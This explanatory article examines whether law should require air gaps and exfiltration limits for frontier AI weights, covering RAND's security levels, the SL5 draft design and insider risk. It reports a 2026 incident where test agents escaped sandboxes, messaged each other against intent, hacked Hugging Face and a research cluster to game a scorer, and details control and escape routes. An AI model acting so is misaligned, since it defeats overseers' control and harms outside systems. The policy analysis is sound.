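# Air-gapping and exfiltration prevention as legal requirements for frontier AI model weights

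## What are model weights, and how can they be kept from leaving?

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google produces them through training, stores them in very large files, and loads them onto specialised chips to run the model. Anyone who obtains the files and has suitable chips can run the model without the developer's restrictions or knowledge. Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data out of the systems meant to hold it. Security engineers have two broad ways to prevent the exfiltration of weights. They can isolate the computers that hold the weights from outside networks, which is called air-gapping, and they can limit what leaves those computers. A government could leave these safeguards to developers or require them by law, at least for frontier models, which match or exceed the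 most capable models of their time.

### What is in the files

A language model is a long chain of arithmetic. It converts the user's text into a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums to the next layer, until the last layer gives a score for every possible next word. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. Training repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The trained model relies on these weights for everything it can do.

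The size of a model's files depends on how many weights it has and how precisely the developer stores each one. Most developers of frontier models disclose neither figure, but some companies publish their weights for anyone to download, and these "open-weight" models give an idea of the scale. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a leading Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion weights. They take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or 1.4 terabytes if every weight is rounded to half a byte, which somewhat reduces quality, according to the technology reporter 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. That is a lot of data to send over a network unnoticed, but it fits on a portable drive.

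A thief might want several things from an AI company besides the weights, including the model's architecture (the plan of its layers), the code that trains and runs it, the training data, and the staff's know-how. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND that supplies much of the field's vocabulary, gives two reasons for putting the weights first. The first is that they are the product of all the other investments, so a thief who has them can skip the training, which someone with only the data and code would still have to pay for. The second is that weights are easier to guard. An engineer can memorise an architecture, which many colleagues need to know anyway, and much training data comes from public sources. But nobody can memorise a terabyte of numbers, and most people who work with a model need only its answers and never have to read the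 weights.

### Training a model and running a stolen one

In 2024 RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those figures are now dated, and they depended on the accounting method. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated $40 million and $30 million for the same two models, counting only energy and the share of the hardware's value used up in training. By that measure, the cost of training a frontier model had multiplied by 2.4 every year since 2016.

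The cost of training has kept rising. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch's data up to July 2026, shows that the most expensive training run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. A single run is only part of what a developer spends. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though that covers all uses of its computers, including service to customers.

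Running a finished model costs very little by comparison. In 2024, RAND estimated the cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which are word fragments that average about three-quarters of a word each. At that price, the $78 million that went into GPT-4 would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. That rate partly reflects newer models that do the same work with less computation, so it overstates how quickly any one stolen model gets cheaper to run. A model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro is also too large for a single machine with consumer graphics cards, as 问舟 points out, which rules out most hobbyists but is little obstacle to a government or a large company.

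### Why a copy cannot be recalled

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft for months, and it cannot remotely delete the thief's copy. Theft also removes the developer's safeguards against misuse, as Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, explains in Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), a podcast interview. Developers monitor their own servers for misuse, but a stolen model runs elsewhere. They also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model to comply.

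Two well-known leaks happened without anyone breaking into the developer's systems. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week someone had posted the files on a public forum. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. RAND was referring to these cases when it counted at least one irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time, "and arguably two". An air gap around Meta's or Mistral's servers would not have prevented either leak, since both companies had already given copies to outsiders.

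Intrusions can also expose model weights. In October 2026 the American company Fireworks AI discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials, and later that month intruders entered its development machines through a breach at an outside cloud supplier. The journalist 林 (2026) reported in *警惕AI資安風險* that the company at first found no sign that anyone had touched its customers' models. On 10 November it confirmed that the intruders had accessed some customers' data sets and incomplete model weights.

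### Three barriers in one building

A data centre might keep the weights on servers in a locked inner room. Researchers would write code and study results on machines in the rest of the building, and a single cable would connect the building to the internet.

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and outside networks. It leaves a hacker in another country with no direct connection for sending commands or copying files. But people can still carry things in and out, someone may have tampered with a server before delivery, and computers give off faint electrical and radio signals that a well-equipped listener nearby can pick up. RAND's catalogue of 38 ways to attack model weights includes digital access to air-gapped networks, and Nevo mentioned that staff at several American nuclear sites had plugged in stray USB sticks. An air gap also prevents customers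 from sending questions to the model.

A weight enclave is a small, separately isolated part of a network that contains the only systems with direct access to the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), places such enclaves inside a larger air-gapped network. An enclave helps when an attacker is already inside the larger network, for instance through a researcher's computer, because that computer cannot read the weights. It does not protect against the programs and administrators that the developer lets into the enclave, and it does not protect the research code outside it.

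An output limit caps how much data can leave a system in a given time. At one gigabit per second, a 1.4-terabyte file takes a little over three hours to transfer. At 100 kilobits per second, it takes about three and a half years, by which time the developer may have caught the thief or the model may be out of date. The limit still works after other defences have failed, provided that it covers every way out and nobody can switch it off from inside. It does not protect small secrets, such as an encryption key or a description of the architecture, which can leave in moments, and it does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

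None of the three stops an outsider from learning from the answers a model gives its paying users. In distillation, a rival asks a model a great many questions and trains its own model on the replies. *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that American security agencies warned in September 2026 that six firms based in China had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Distillation doesn't move the weights, so the rival gets an imitation and still has to pay for training.

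A law would have to distinguish an air-gapped network from one behind a firewall, though people sometimes use "air-gapped" loosely for both. A firewall filters a live connection, letting some traffic through and blocking the rest. A segmented network has several zones with filters of this kind between them. Both are useful, but because the connection remains, both depend on the filters having correct rules and no exploitable flaws. A true air gap leaves no traffic to filter. Some networks are harder to classify. The one in the draft by Thiergart and colleagues has no link to the internet, but it may join buildings in different cities over encrypted lines, and the draft leaves open whether such long lines can withstand a hostile state.

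### Who is trying to get in

How much protection a developer needs depends on the attacker. RAND sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the attacker's money, skill and access, and defined a matching security level for each.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
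| SL2 | OC2: professionals looking for an easy opportunity | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups making a modest effort |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal hacker groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the strongest states put first |

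The definition of SL5 is more cautious than those of the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" thwart its class of attacker, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most of them. Thiergart and colleagues describe an OC5 operation as comparable to a thousand people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

To decide which safeguards belong at which level, RAND interviewed some thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The experts helped to score how feasible each of the 38 attacks was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. RAND then placed each safeguard in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it guards against, and made adjustments after further consultation. Each level also includes all the safeguards from the levels below it. SL2 keeps weights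 off laptops and calls for an outside penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in and find weaknesses), but it allows untracked copies on the company's internal servers.

SL3 confines stored weights to a few centrally managed places, on machines that share no space with less secure work, so that an employee cannot simply make another copy. SL4 keeps them in systems physically separate from the outside world except for a few controlled connections, where hardware limits the output. SL5 requires either a completely isolated network or a tamperproof device that can run and adjust the model but cannot release its weights. SL4 is therefore strict segmentation with an output limit, and a true air gap first appears in the storage requirements at SL5, as one of two options.

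SL3 is also the first level to address insider threat, the risk that someone with authorised access steals the weights or helps a thief. In Nevo's example, fifty employees can read the weights, and each has a 98 per cent chance of not leaking them. The chance that none of them does is 0.98 to the fiftieth power, or about 36 per cent, which leaves nearly a two-in-three chance of a leak. The calculation assumes the fifty act independently, and the 98 per cent is a guess, but it shows why RAND wants fewer people with full access, however trustworthy each seems.

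SL4 adds confidential computing, which uses hardware to shield data from the rest of the machine while a chip is processing it. It usually comes with attestation, a signed statement from the hardware identifying the device and the software it is running. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, but that the technology was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

They agreed much less about the upper levels as a whole. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also argued heatedly about output limits, which some called extremely useful with little disruption to legitimate work and others called ineffective and severely disruptive. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024 and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community.

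A legislator who wanted to write the levels into a statute would also have to consider that RAND describes its lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. RAND meant them to help security teams judge how much protection a given set of measures is likely to provide. Thiergart and colleagues have since begun to make the top level auditable by writing their draft as a supplement to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls.

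## Why might a government require these safeguards?

Companies normally decide for themselves how to guard their property, because they bear the loss if someone steals it. The argument for treating model weights differently has four premises:

1. Theft harms people other than the developer.
2. Nobody can undo the harm afterwards.
3. A developer gains on its competitors by spending less on security than they do.
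4. The likely thieves include states, which a company cannot hold off alone.

If these premises hold, developers without a legal requirement will guard their weights less carefully than the public would want, and a fine or lawsuit after a theft will come too late. The public evidence is stronger for some premises than for others.

### Who bears the loss

A developer may spend too little on security because part of the harm from a theft falls on outsiders, which economists call an externality. In a hypothetical case, a security measure costs $200 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10 to 5 per cent. If a theft would cost the developer $1 billion in lost business, the measure saves it $50 million a year on average, too little to justify the expense. If the theft would also do $9 billion of damage to other people, the measure saves society as a whole $500 million a year,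 more than it costs. The market-failure argument rests on this difference between the developer's savings and society's. Liability law could narrow the difference by making the developer pay for the damage, but only if victims could trace an attack to a stolen model and the developer could afford to compensate them.

The best recent evidence of damage to outsiders comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. The agents broke into the production servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI's customers were unaffected. Nobody had stolen the agents, but they were running with reduced safeguards, as a stolen model might. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a model's tendency to attack computer infrastructure during this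 test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the commercial product's instructions and software, which a thief could leave out.

Outsiders might also benefit from a theft, for instance if it brought them cheaper AI. RAND researchers Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) discuss the methods behind AI models in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, and say it is highly contested whether society gains or loses when broad improvements in AI spread without permission. The first premise is therefore stronger for models with specific dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make weapons, than for a model that is merely the best on the market.

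A thief can keep a stolen copy of a model's weights indefinitely, but the advantage it gives fades as better models are released. Someone who stole GPT-4's weights in 2023 would now have a model that newer ones, including some that anyone can download, have long since overtaken. The thief might still have done irreparable harm in the meantime. A government therefore has reason to require strong protection while a model is new and to let the requirement lapse later.

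### Security in a race

Two rival developers might both prefer that both be careful. But each would do better still if only the other were careful, while it spent its own time and money on its next model. A law that binds both removes the temptation to neglect safeguards in this way.

OpenAI's response to the July breach shows that tightening security can slow development. The company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. It moved staff to security and safety work, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledged "significant cost and delays to frontier research". A competitor that changed nothing would have gained that time. But OpenAI describes the pause as its own decision, so companies sometimes put security first despite competitive pressure.

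Events in the weeks before the breach were less reassuring. On 5 July, OpenAI's security staff found that someone or something had gained administrator control of a shared service in the research environment. The staff took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known route in, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI's technical report does not attribute the resumption to pressure from rivals, so the episode is consistent with the third premise but does not prove it.

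A national law also binds only the developers within its reach. If security slows them down, foreign rivals gain time to catch up, which is a drawback for a government that mainly wants to stay ahead.

### Thieves with a state behind them

American prosecutors have brought charges over AI secrets, though neither of the two cases here concerns model weights. In 2024 the Justice Department obtained an indictment accusing a former Google engineer of passing stolen AI trade secrets to two companies in China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In October 2026 prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with bugging an executive conference room with a hidden recorder, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. Both defendants had worked at the companies involved, and an air gap around the weights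 would not have stopped a hidden recorder.

Official warnings have focused on China. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly Chinese ones, of extracting American AI technology on an industrial scale. In September three American security agencies issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop reports that the agencies alleged distillation, or training on another model's answers, was "the core" of these companies' development strategy. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies also said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

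A state that knows about distillation isn't necessarily directing it, and distillation copies a model's capabilities without taking its weights. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Mahmood predicted that the methods would escalate until they had substantial support from China's national security apparatus. The warnings are good evidence that Chinese companies want the capabilities of American models, but weaker evidence that a state is trying to steal the weights. Still, a lack of public cases is only mildly comforting, because an intelligence service that succeeded would have good reason to keep quiet.

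The abilities of 2026 models make the fourth premise more worrying, because they may put advanced attacks within reach of weaker groups. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, disclosed that their models had broken out during testing before release and hacked real systems. OpenAI concluded that defenders should stop assuming that a sophisticated operation needs continuous human direction. RAND's classes of attacker depend partly on skill. If software can supply much of that skill, a criminal group may be able to do what only a state agency could do when RAND collected its experts' scores for the 2024 report. A law that based its safeguards on those scores would need regular revision. Defenders have the same tools, and Hugging Face used its own AI agents to detect and stop the intruders.

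Even if the fourth premise is well supported, it is an argument for government assistance at least as much as for a legal mandate. RAND expected that developers would need the national security community's help to defend against the strongest states, and ordering a company to do something it cannot do alone achieves little.

### Three purposes, three kinds of rule

A legislator could want weights kept secure to stop misuse, to preserve a national lead in AI, or to prevent an AI system from copying itself elsewhere. People often give these reasons together, but each leads to a different statute.

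A rule to stop misuse would cover any model that can do serious harm, regardless of its developer or commercial rank. It would have to protect the weights from criminals as well as spies. If criminals were the only concern, RAND's SL3, which is designed to stop crime syndicates and insiders, might be enough. The duty could end once equally dangerous models were freely available, since a thief would then have nothing to gain.

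To keep a national lead, a government would have to protect the most advanced models even if they are harmless. Its rule would need the higher security levels because the relevant attackers are rival states and their companies. It would also have to restrict developers from publishing their weights, since publication gives rival states the weights without any theft. A rule meant to prevent misuse could allow developers to publish harmless models.

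Staff background checks and guards don't prevent a model from copying itself, because the model is already running on the developer's computers with the developer's permission. A rule against self-copying would have to apply during training and testing, before any release, and to research models that the company never intends to sell. It would need to separate where models act from where the weights are stored, and to put the output limit where no program inside can change it. Whether other companies have published similar models matters much less here, because the aim is to keep a particular system under its developer's control.

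### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 incident comes closest to a public test of that last concern. OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet connection. However, the agents could install software packages through a shared internal service that could reach the internet. OpenAI (2026) described the arrangement as "highly isolated" when it first disclosed the breach.

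By late May, agents in training had already used the service to leave each other messages and reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed some of this. On 8 July, the day after testing resumed, agents got out again through a previously unknown flaw. Between 11 and 13 July, they got into Hugging Face's production systems by using flaws in its software and login credentials that its users had accidentally left in public. They went from running commands on one part of a server to administrator-level control across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

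Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, notes that OpenAI also informed European AI regulators.

The evaluation organisation METR sent two investigators to OpenAI, along with one from the safety research group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that communicated with each other, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and about 700 that joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

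The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Most of the discussion was about the 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. OpenAI at first said that the agents were after the solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it.

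OpenAI says the agents took credentials, limited internal data, four private code repositories and some test files from Hugging Face. It does not list model weights, but it also does not expressly say that the agents took none. METR did not examine the extent of the breach. The Record reports that Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts.

Agents also attacked OpenAI itself. Axios reports that by 19 July they had administrator control of a research cluster and could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI later moved the weights of the main research model involved and of closely related models into restricted storage, removed the copies researchers were using, and began changing the encryption keys.

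Nobody has reported that the agents tried to copy themselves. To do so, they would have had to reach the weights, move them out and find enough chips to run them. One of the larger files they downloaded was 731 megabytes, while the compressed weights of a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro are roughly 1,900 times that size. But the incident did show that agents pursuing only a test score can get past isolation their developer trusts and take over outside machines to work from, which are two of the harder parts of an escape.

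The breach also shows why the wording of a law would matter. A statute that prohibited only "direct internet access" would have permitted OpenAI's set-up, because the sandboxes were connected indirectly, through a service that had at least one exploitable flaw. A true air gap would have left the agents no network route to Hugging Face. OpenAI has since tightened its network controls. It estimates, with hindsight, that its current monitoring of the agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

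### Do developers need to be told?

Weights are among the most valuable things an AI company owns, so it has a commercial motive to protect them. Critics of a mandate can point out that developers understand their own systems better than a regulator does, and that OpenAI spent considerable money responding to the July breach.

Developers' own motive to protect their weights probably suffices for ordinary precautions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already take the basic steps they recommend for protecting know-how. But a company's motive extends only to its own losses, as in the invented example of the $200 million measure, and the shortfall in protection is likely to be largest for the expensive defences against states. The motive is also weaker for models that earn nothing. The system that did most of the hacking in July was a research model that OpenAI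 never meant to sell. OpenAI would have lost few customers if that model had been stolen, yet it may have been one of the most dangerous models the company had.

### What if a free model does the same a few months later?

The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the best closed ones. OpenAI expects that other companies' models, including open ones, will soon match the hacking abilities its agents showed in July. If the gap were six months, even perfect security would delay malicious actors' access to a given ability by only six months, and someone would have to decide whether that delay was worth the money.

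This objection is strong when the goal is to prevent misuse. The reply depends on how defenders use the delay, because a few months' head start is nearly useless unless they spend the time improving defenses. After the July breach, for example, OpenAI told the maker of the package service about the flaws its own agents had found and helped test the repairs. It also gave Hugging Face special access to its models for defensive work.

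A government that wants to stay ahead has reason to guard even a short lead. Followers may also owe some of their speed to the leaders' models. The American agencies accuse companies including Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3.1 Pro, of relying on distillation. If the accusation is right, the followers might fall further behind without access to those models.

A government could instead try to close the gap by restricting open models, but that would hurt defenders too. The Record reports that when Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, the safety filters of leading commercial models blocked the work. The team finished the analysis with an open-weight model on its own machines.

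### Know-how and imitation

The last objection is that a rival can catch up without obtaining the weights, by learning the methods that produced them or imitating the model's answers.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied the first route for RAND in July 2026. They define algorithmic insights as the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights are very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. The insights are also hard to secure, because they exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Participants in the study's workshop thought that even the idea behind the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

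The study drew on 20 experts and lists 44 ways to obtain insights, in nine categories. The experts rated human spying and weaknesses in staff and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. The researchers then set out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, to match RAND's five classes of attacker:

| Level | Typical measures |
|---|---|
| ISL1 and ISL2 | Basic security and established good practice |
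| ISL3 | Formal classification of information, programmes against insider threats, divided networks, checks on suppliers |
| ISL4 and ISL5 | Isolated and shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, limits on researchers' travel and communication |

The main principle at every level from ISL2 up is compartmentalisation, which means limiting how many people know the whole of anything important. At the top levels this would interfere with daily research more than guarding weights does, because conversations, unlike weights, can't be kept in an enclave. RAND takes no position on which insights should be protected this way.

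Imitating a model by distillation is even easier to attempt. MeriTalk reports that the agencies allege the six Chinese companies collected billions of tokens in millions of exchanges from late 2024 onwards. At RAND's 2024 estimate of running costs, generating a billion tokens costs at most about $5,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. An air gap does not stop distillation, so developers need other remedies, such as checking who their customers are and looking for suspicious patterns in their questions.

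Neither distilling a model nor stealing the insights behind it gives a rival everything that stealing the weights would. Kratsios conceded that distilled models do not match the full capabilities of the originals, but warned that imitators can strip out the safety measures, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). An insight is in some ways more valuable than any one set of weights because it is useful across many generations of models. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that a stolen training recipe helps only someone with the computing power, data and engineers to use it, whereas stolen weights work immediately. Weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them, so they treat suitable protection for weights as a precondition for protecting insights.

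How much the objection matters therefore depends on who the thief is. A criminal group could do little with a training recipe and might struggle to train a good imitation, so securing the weights blocks its most direct route to a frontier model without safeguards. A state with capable laboratories has other options. If the law is meant to keep the country ahead of such a state, it will also need rules about customers' bulk queries and researchers' secrets. Those rules would reach much further into how AI companies work than rules about weights.

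## How would an air-gapped facility for model weights work?

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has published a detailed design for such a facility in a draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach Security Level 5 (SL5) by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, as did Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Frontier developers' best current practice falls short of SL5, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a project description by the group's host, the Institute for Security and Technology. The draft is therefore a plan for a facility that does not yet exist.

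The first version covers only what takes years to arrange, mainly buildings, chips and staff. A company that had prepared these could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The SL5 Task Force (2026) updated the text in June but still numbers it version 0.1, so a legislator who borrowed from it now would be using an early draft.

Thiergart and colleagues designed their network for a company whose best models are close to doing AI research by themselves and are worth more to it internally than as a product. The network handles training, research and internal use, and the public has no access to it. If the company also sold access to the same model, it would need another copy of the weights on machines that customers could reach, and a thief could target that copy instead.

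### The network and its enclaves

The air gap surrounds the whole network, including the researchers' workstations, ordinary servers and the company's less dangerous models. The network can cover several sites, such as a data centre and an office in San Francisco, joined by encrypted lines. Each line passes through two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers, a practice the NSA calls the "Rule of Two". If an attacker had a 1 per cent chance of knowing a way through each device, the chance of getting through both would be 1 in 10,000, assuming their weaknesses are unrelated. The chance would be much higher if both makers had used the same faulty component.

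The weight enclaves inside this network hold the systems for training a protected model, running it, adjusting it and studying its internal workings. Each enclave must fit within a single facility, and no line may connect one enclave directly to another. To move a model between enclaves, a company must physically carry it on encrypted drives, because sending it over a line would exceed the enclave's output limit. An attacker who tapped the lines between cities would therefore not find whole models on them. The rule would also make it very hard to train one model at several sites.

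The draft calls the enclaves "air-gapped subnetworks", but only the outer network has an air gap in the strict sense. Code and questions enter an enclave from the surrounding network through a controlled connection, and answers return the same way. A statute that required a literal air gap around the weights themselves would prohibit the draft's arrangement.

### The rooms

Every machine on the network, and every desk from which someone can use it, must be in a room that the draft calls a Red Zone. The room must be built to Intelligence Community Directive 705, the US intelligence agencies' standard for handling classified material, although the company's own security chief would certify it. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken, soundproof barrier, normally without windows. People enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind a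 colleague. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden inside. If an alarm goes off, guards must respond within 5 minutes if the protected material is lying open, or 15 minutes if it is locked away.

The rooms also need metal shielding and a filtered power supply to contain the computers' stray signals. Inside the enclaves, the server cabinets need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power.

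The draft requires traffic from an enclave to travel through hardened, alarmed conduit once it leaves the Red Zone, even if it is encrypted. American practice for classified rooms requires such conduit only for unencrypted traffic. The draft is inconsistent about how far the rule extends. Its overview mentions conduit for "nearby connections", while the detailed specification covers all enclave traffic. Under the specification, a researcher in San Francisco querying a model in another state would need hundreds of miles of alarmed conduit.

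More or fewer of the directive's rules apply depending on what the company is trying to prevent. Thiergart and colleagues distinguish the theft of weights and encryption keys from sabotage, the theft of research methods, and the dangers of an AI system acting on its own. Soundproofing, for example, protects research methods, which people discuss aloud, much more than it protects weights. A law meant only to protect weights could probably omit some of the more expensive construction requirements.

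### How a piece of code gets in

Suppose a researcher wants to use a free software library from the internet to train a frontier model. The library first goes to a staging area physically separate from the company's internal systems. Automatic tools there check it for malicious code and for content meant to manipulate AI models, such as hidden instructions to ignore safety rules. Anything suspicious is quarantined until a person reviews it, though a company with too many false alarms may review only a sample. Training data goes through the same process.

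This is the weakest of the checks because, according to the draft, even the best available detectors are not good enough to stop a sophisticated attacker. Under the draft, companies should record which version of the detector examined each item so that they can scan everything again when a better one comes out. The staging area still closes the route OpenAI's agents used to escape in July 2026, because no system inside the network has a live connection for requesting software.

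Once the library is on the main network, the researcher can experiment with it fairly freely. Code that has not had a full human review, including experiments written by AI models, may run there in confined virtual machines. Thiergart and colleagues allow this so that research can move quickly. An agent that broke out of its virtual machine would still be outside the enclave, on a network without internet access. The draft contains no safeguards designed specifically for AI systems that work against their developer, but many of the defences against foreign spies would also hinder such systems.

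The rules are much stricter at the enclave. It runs only programs that the company has tested, approved and cryptographically signed. The signature is a code calculated from the exact contents of the file, so it no longer matches if someone changes even one character. Nobody can write or edit code interactively inside the enclave, so a researcher who finds a bug has to fix it outside and have the new version tested and signed. Two people must also approve operations on the weights, and at least one of them must be a custodian with the highest clearance. The AI chips then check the program's signature again before running it.

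A signature proves that the program is the one the reviewers approved, but they may not have understood everything in it. If the free library contained a flaw that the staging area and the testers both missed, the flaw would still reach the chip in a validly signed program, and the company would be relying on the enclave's output limit to keep the weights in.

### How a result gets out

After the program has run, the enclave's systems reduce the amount of data needed to show the researcher how well the model did, for instance by removing the model's working notes or averaging thousands of scores into a few numbers. The result then passes through the hardware that enforces the output limit. Other tools track the total data leaving and scan for unusual traffic patterns and information hidden in innocent-looking files. The result goes to a workstation in the Red Zone if the researcher is in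 the same building. Otherwise, it also passes through the pair of encryption devices at the edge of each site.

The draft sets out no procedure for moving information from the air-gapped network to the outside world. A company that spends billions on automated research would want to publish papers, send designs to manufacturers and release products based on the findings. But the draft counts a model's outputs among the things to protect, since a rival could train on them, so the company can't release them without checking them first.

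Governments face the same problem with classified networks. NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue the draft builds on, describes specialised filters that inspect files passing between networks of different sensitivity, and notes that ordinary commercial products generally lack them. RAND calls for transfer policies at SL5 strict enough to stop even approved staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. A regulator would have to turn that aim into a procedure, with a maximum file size, a list of permitted formats and someone responsible for each release. The procedure would have to be strict enough for the air gap to be effective, but not so strict that companies have a strong incentive to work around it.

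### Who may go in

The draft assigns every job to one of five "sensitivity levels", according to how much access it gives to protected models and critical systems. The obligations increase with each level:

| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Confidentiality agreement; periodic criminal-record checks; audits of computer accounts |
| SenL-3 | Duty to report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
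| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and referees; notice of travel; duty to follow two-person approval |
| SenL-5 | Intensive monitoring; special rules for weight custodians; restrictions after leaving the company |

The company repeats its background checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at SenL-5 may be in a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

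The two-person rule makes theft by an insider considerably harder. In Nevo's example of fifty employees, the chance of at least one leaker was about 64 per cent, but the chance of at least two is 26 per cent. Those two would also have to find each other without approaching an honest colleague by mistake. The rule works best in a small group, because with twenty employees the chance of at least two leakers falls to 6 per cent.

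The draft's other rules have the opposite effect. Every desk with network access is in a Red Zone, so each researcher needs either the highest clearance or a constant escort who has it. A company with several hundred researchers would have to give much of its staff the clearance meant for a few custodians, or employ many escorts. The enclave reduces the resulting risk, because most of these people could use a model without being able to read its weights. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

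### RAND's exception for models in use

RAND's SL5 benchmark is less strict on isolation than the task force's draft. It requires complete isolation for stored weights "except for production use", meaning the copies that serve customers. This is a large exception, because the model a company most needs to protect is often the one it sells. RAND made the exception reluctantly, because it believed in 2024 that ready-made products and standard industry practice could not defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

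The tamperproof device that RAND suggested as the alternative is still a proposal. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls it a "secure weight module" and describes hardware that would store the weights and do all the computing behind a tamper-resistant barrier, with no general-purpose software and only a few permitted commands. Until someone builds this device, a law could require RAND's full isolation for models in development and those a company keeps for itself, but not for those it sells online.

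RAND also recommends that companies put security before keeping a service running. At SL5, staff may not plug an outside device into the isolated network even to diagnose a critical fault. The SL5 benchmark calls for eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3, on the assumption that a leading state will already know how to defeat several of them.

At SL3, researchers can do much of their work without an air gap. Authorised users access the weights only through software designed to make copying difficult, with code kept as small and simple as possible. This is much cheaper than an enclave in a shielded room, and RAND thinks well-designed interfaces of this kind can ease much of the conflict between security and productivity. But it depends on the software working as intended, and from SL4 upwards RAND does not trust software alone at the most critical points.

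### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

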